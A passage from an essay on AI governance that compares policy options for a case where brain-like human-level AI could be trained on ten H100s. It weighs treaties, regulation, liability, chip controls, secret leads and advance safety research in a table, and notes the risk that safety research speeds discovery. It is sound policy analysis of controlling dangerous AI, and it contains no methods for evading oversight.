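Studying brain-like AI for safety could speed up its discovery. Byrnes regards inventing the new paradigm as part of the problem, even when the inventors mean well. Safety researchers could publish tests and ideas about a system's goals while withholding anything that would help it learn more efficiently, but the two may be hard to separate. Their work could also turn out not to apply if the eventual algorithm differs from what they expect. Even so, research in advance requires no surveillance or agreement between governments, so it is one of the few options a small group can begin on its own.

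### The options compared

The table covers the case in which ten H100s are enough to train a human-level AI. The last column shows which options depend on who makes the discovery.

| Option | What somebody must observe | Whom it must reach | Cost in liberty or research | Before or after the algorithm is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits on research and training | Small clusters and unpublished research | Nearly every government, and researchers in several fields | Very high | Mostly before, and hard to enforce even then |
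| Regulation of large developers | Company spending | Five to ten American firms | Low for everyone else | Before, only if a large firm makes the discovery; afterwards, small teams still escape |
| Rules based on tested ability | A trained or partly trained system | Every developer who could build one | Moderate | Only once there is a system to test |
| Liability and insurance | Who caused the harm, or who is uninsured | Developers and their backers | Low to moderate | Both, but weak against people with few assets |
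| Controls on consumer chips | What millions of devices are doing | Owners of powerful computers | Very high | Little use before; only partial coverage afterwards |
| Hardening and screening | Attacks and orders for dangerous materials | DNA suppliers, hospitals, software companies and others | Low | Both, but weak against a superintelligence |
| A secret lead | Whether rivals are catching up | The group that makes the discovery | Less open science and little outside oversight | After the discovery, until the method spreads |
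| Safety research in advance | Nothing about who is building AI | Whoever builds the system, above all the first team | Low, with some risk of helping the discovery | The work comes before; the benefit comes after |
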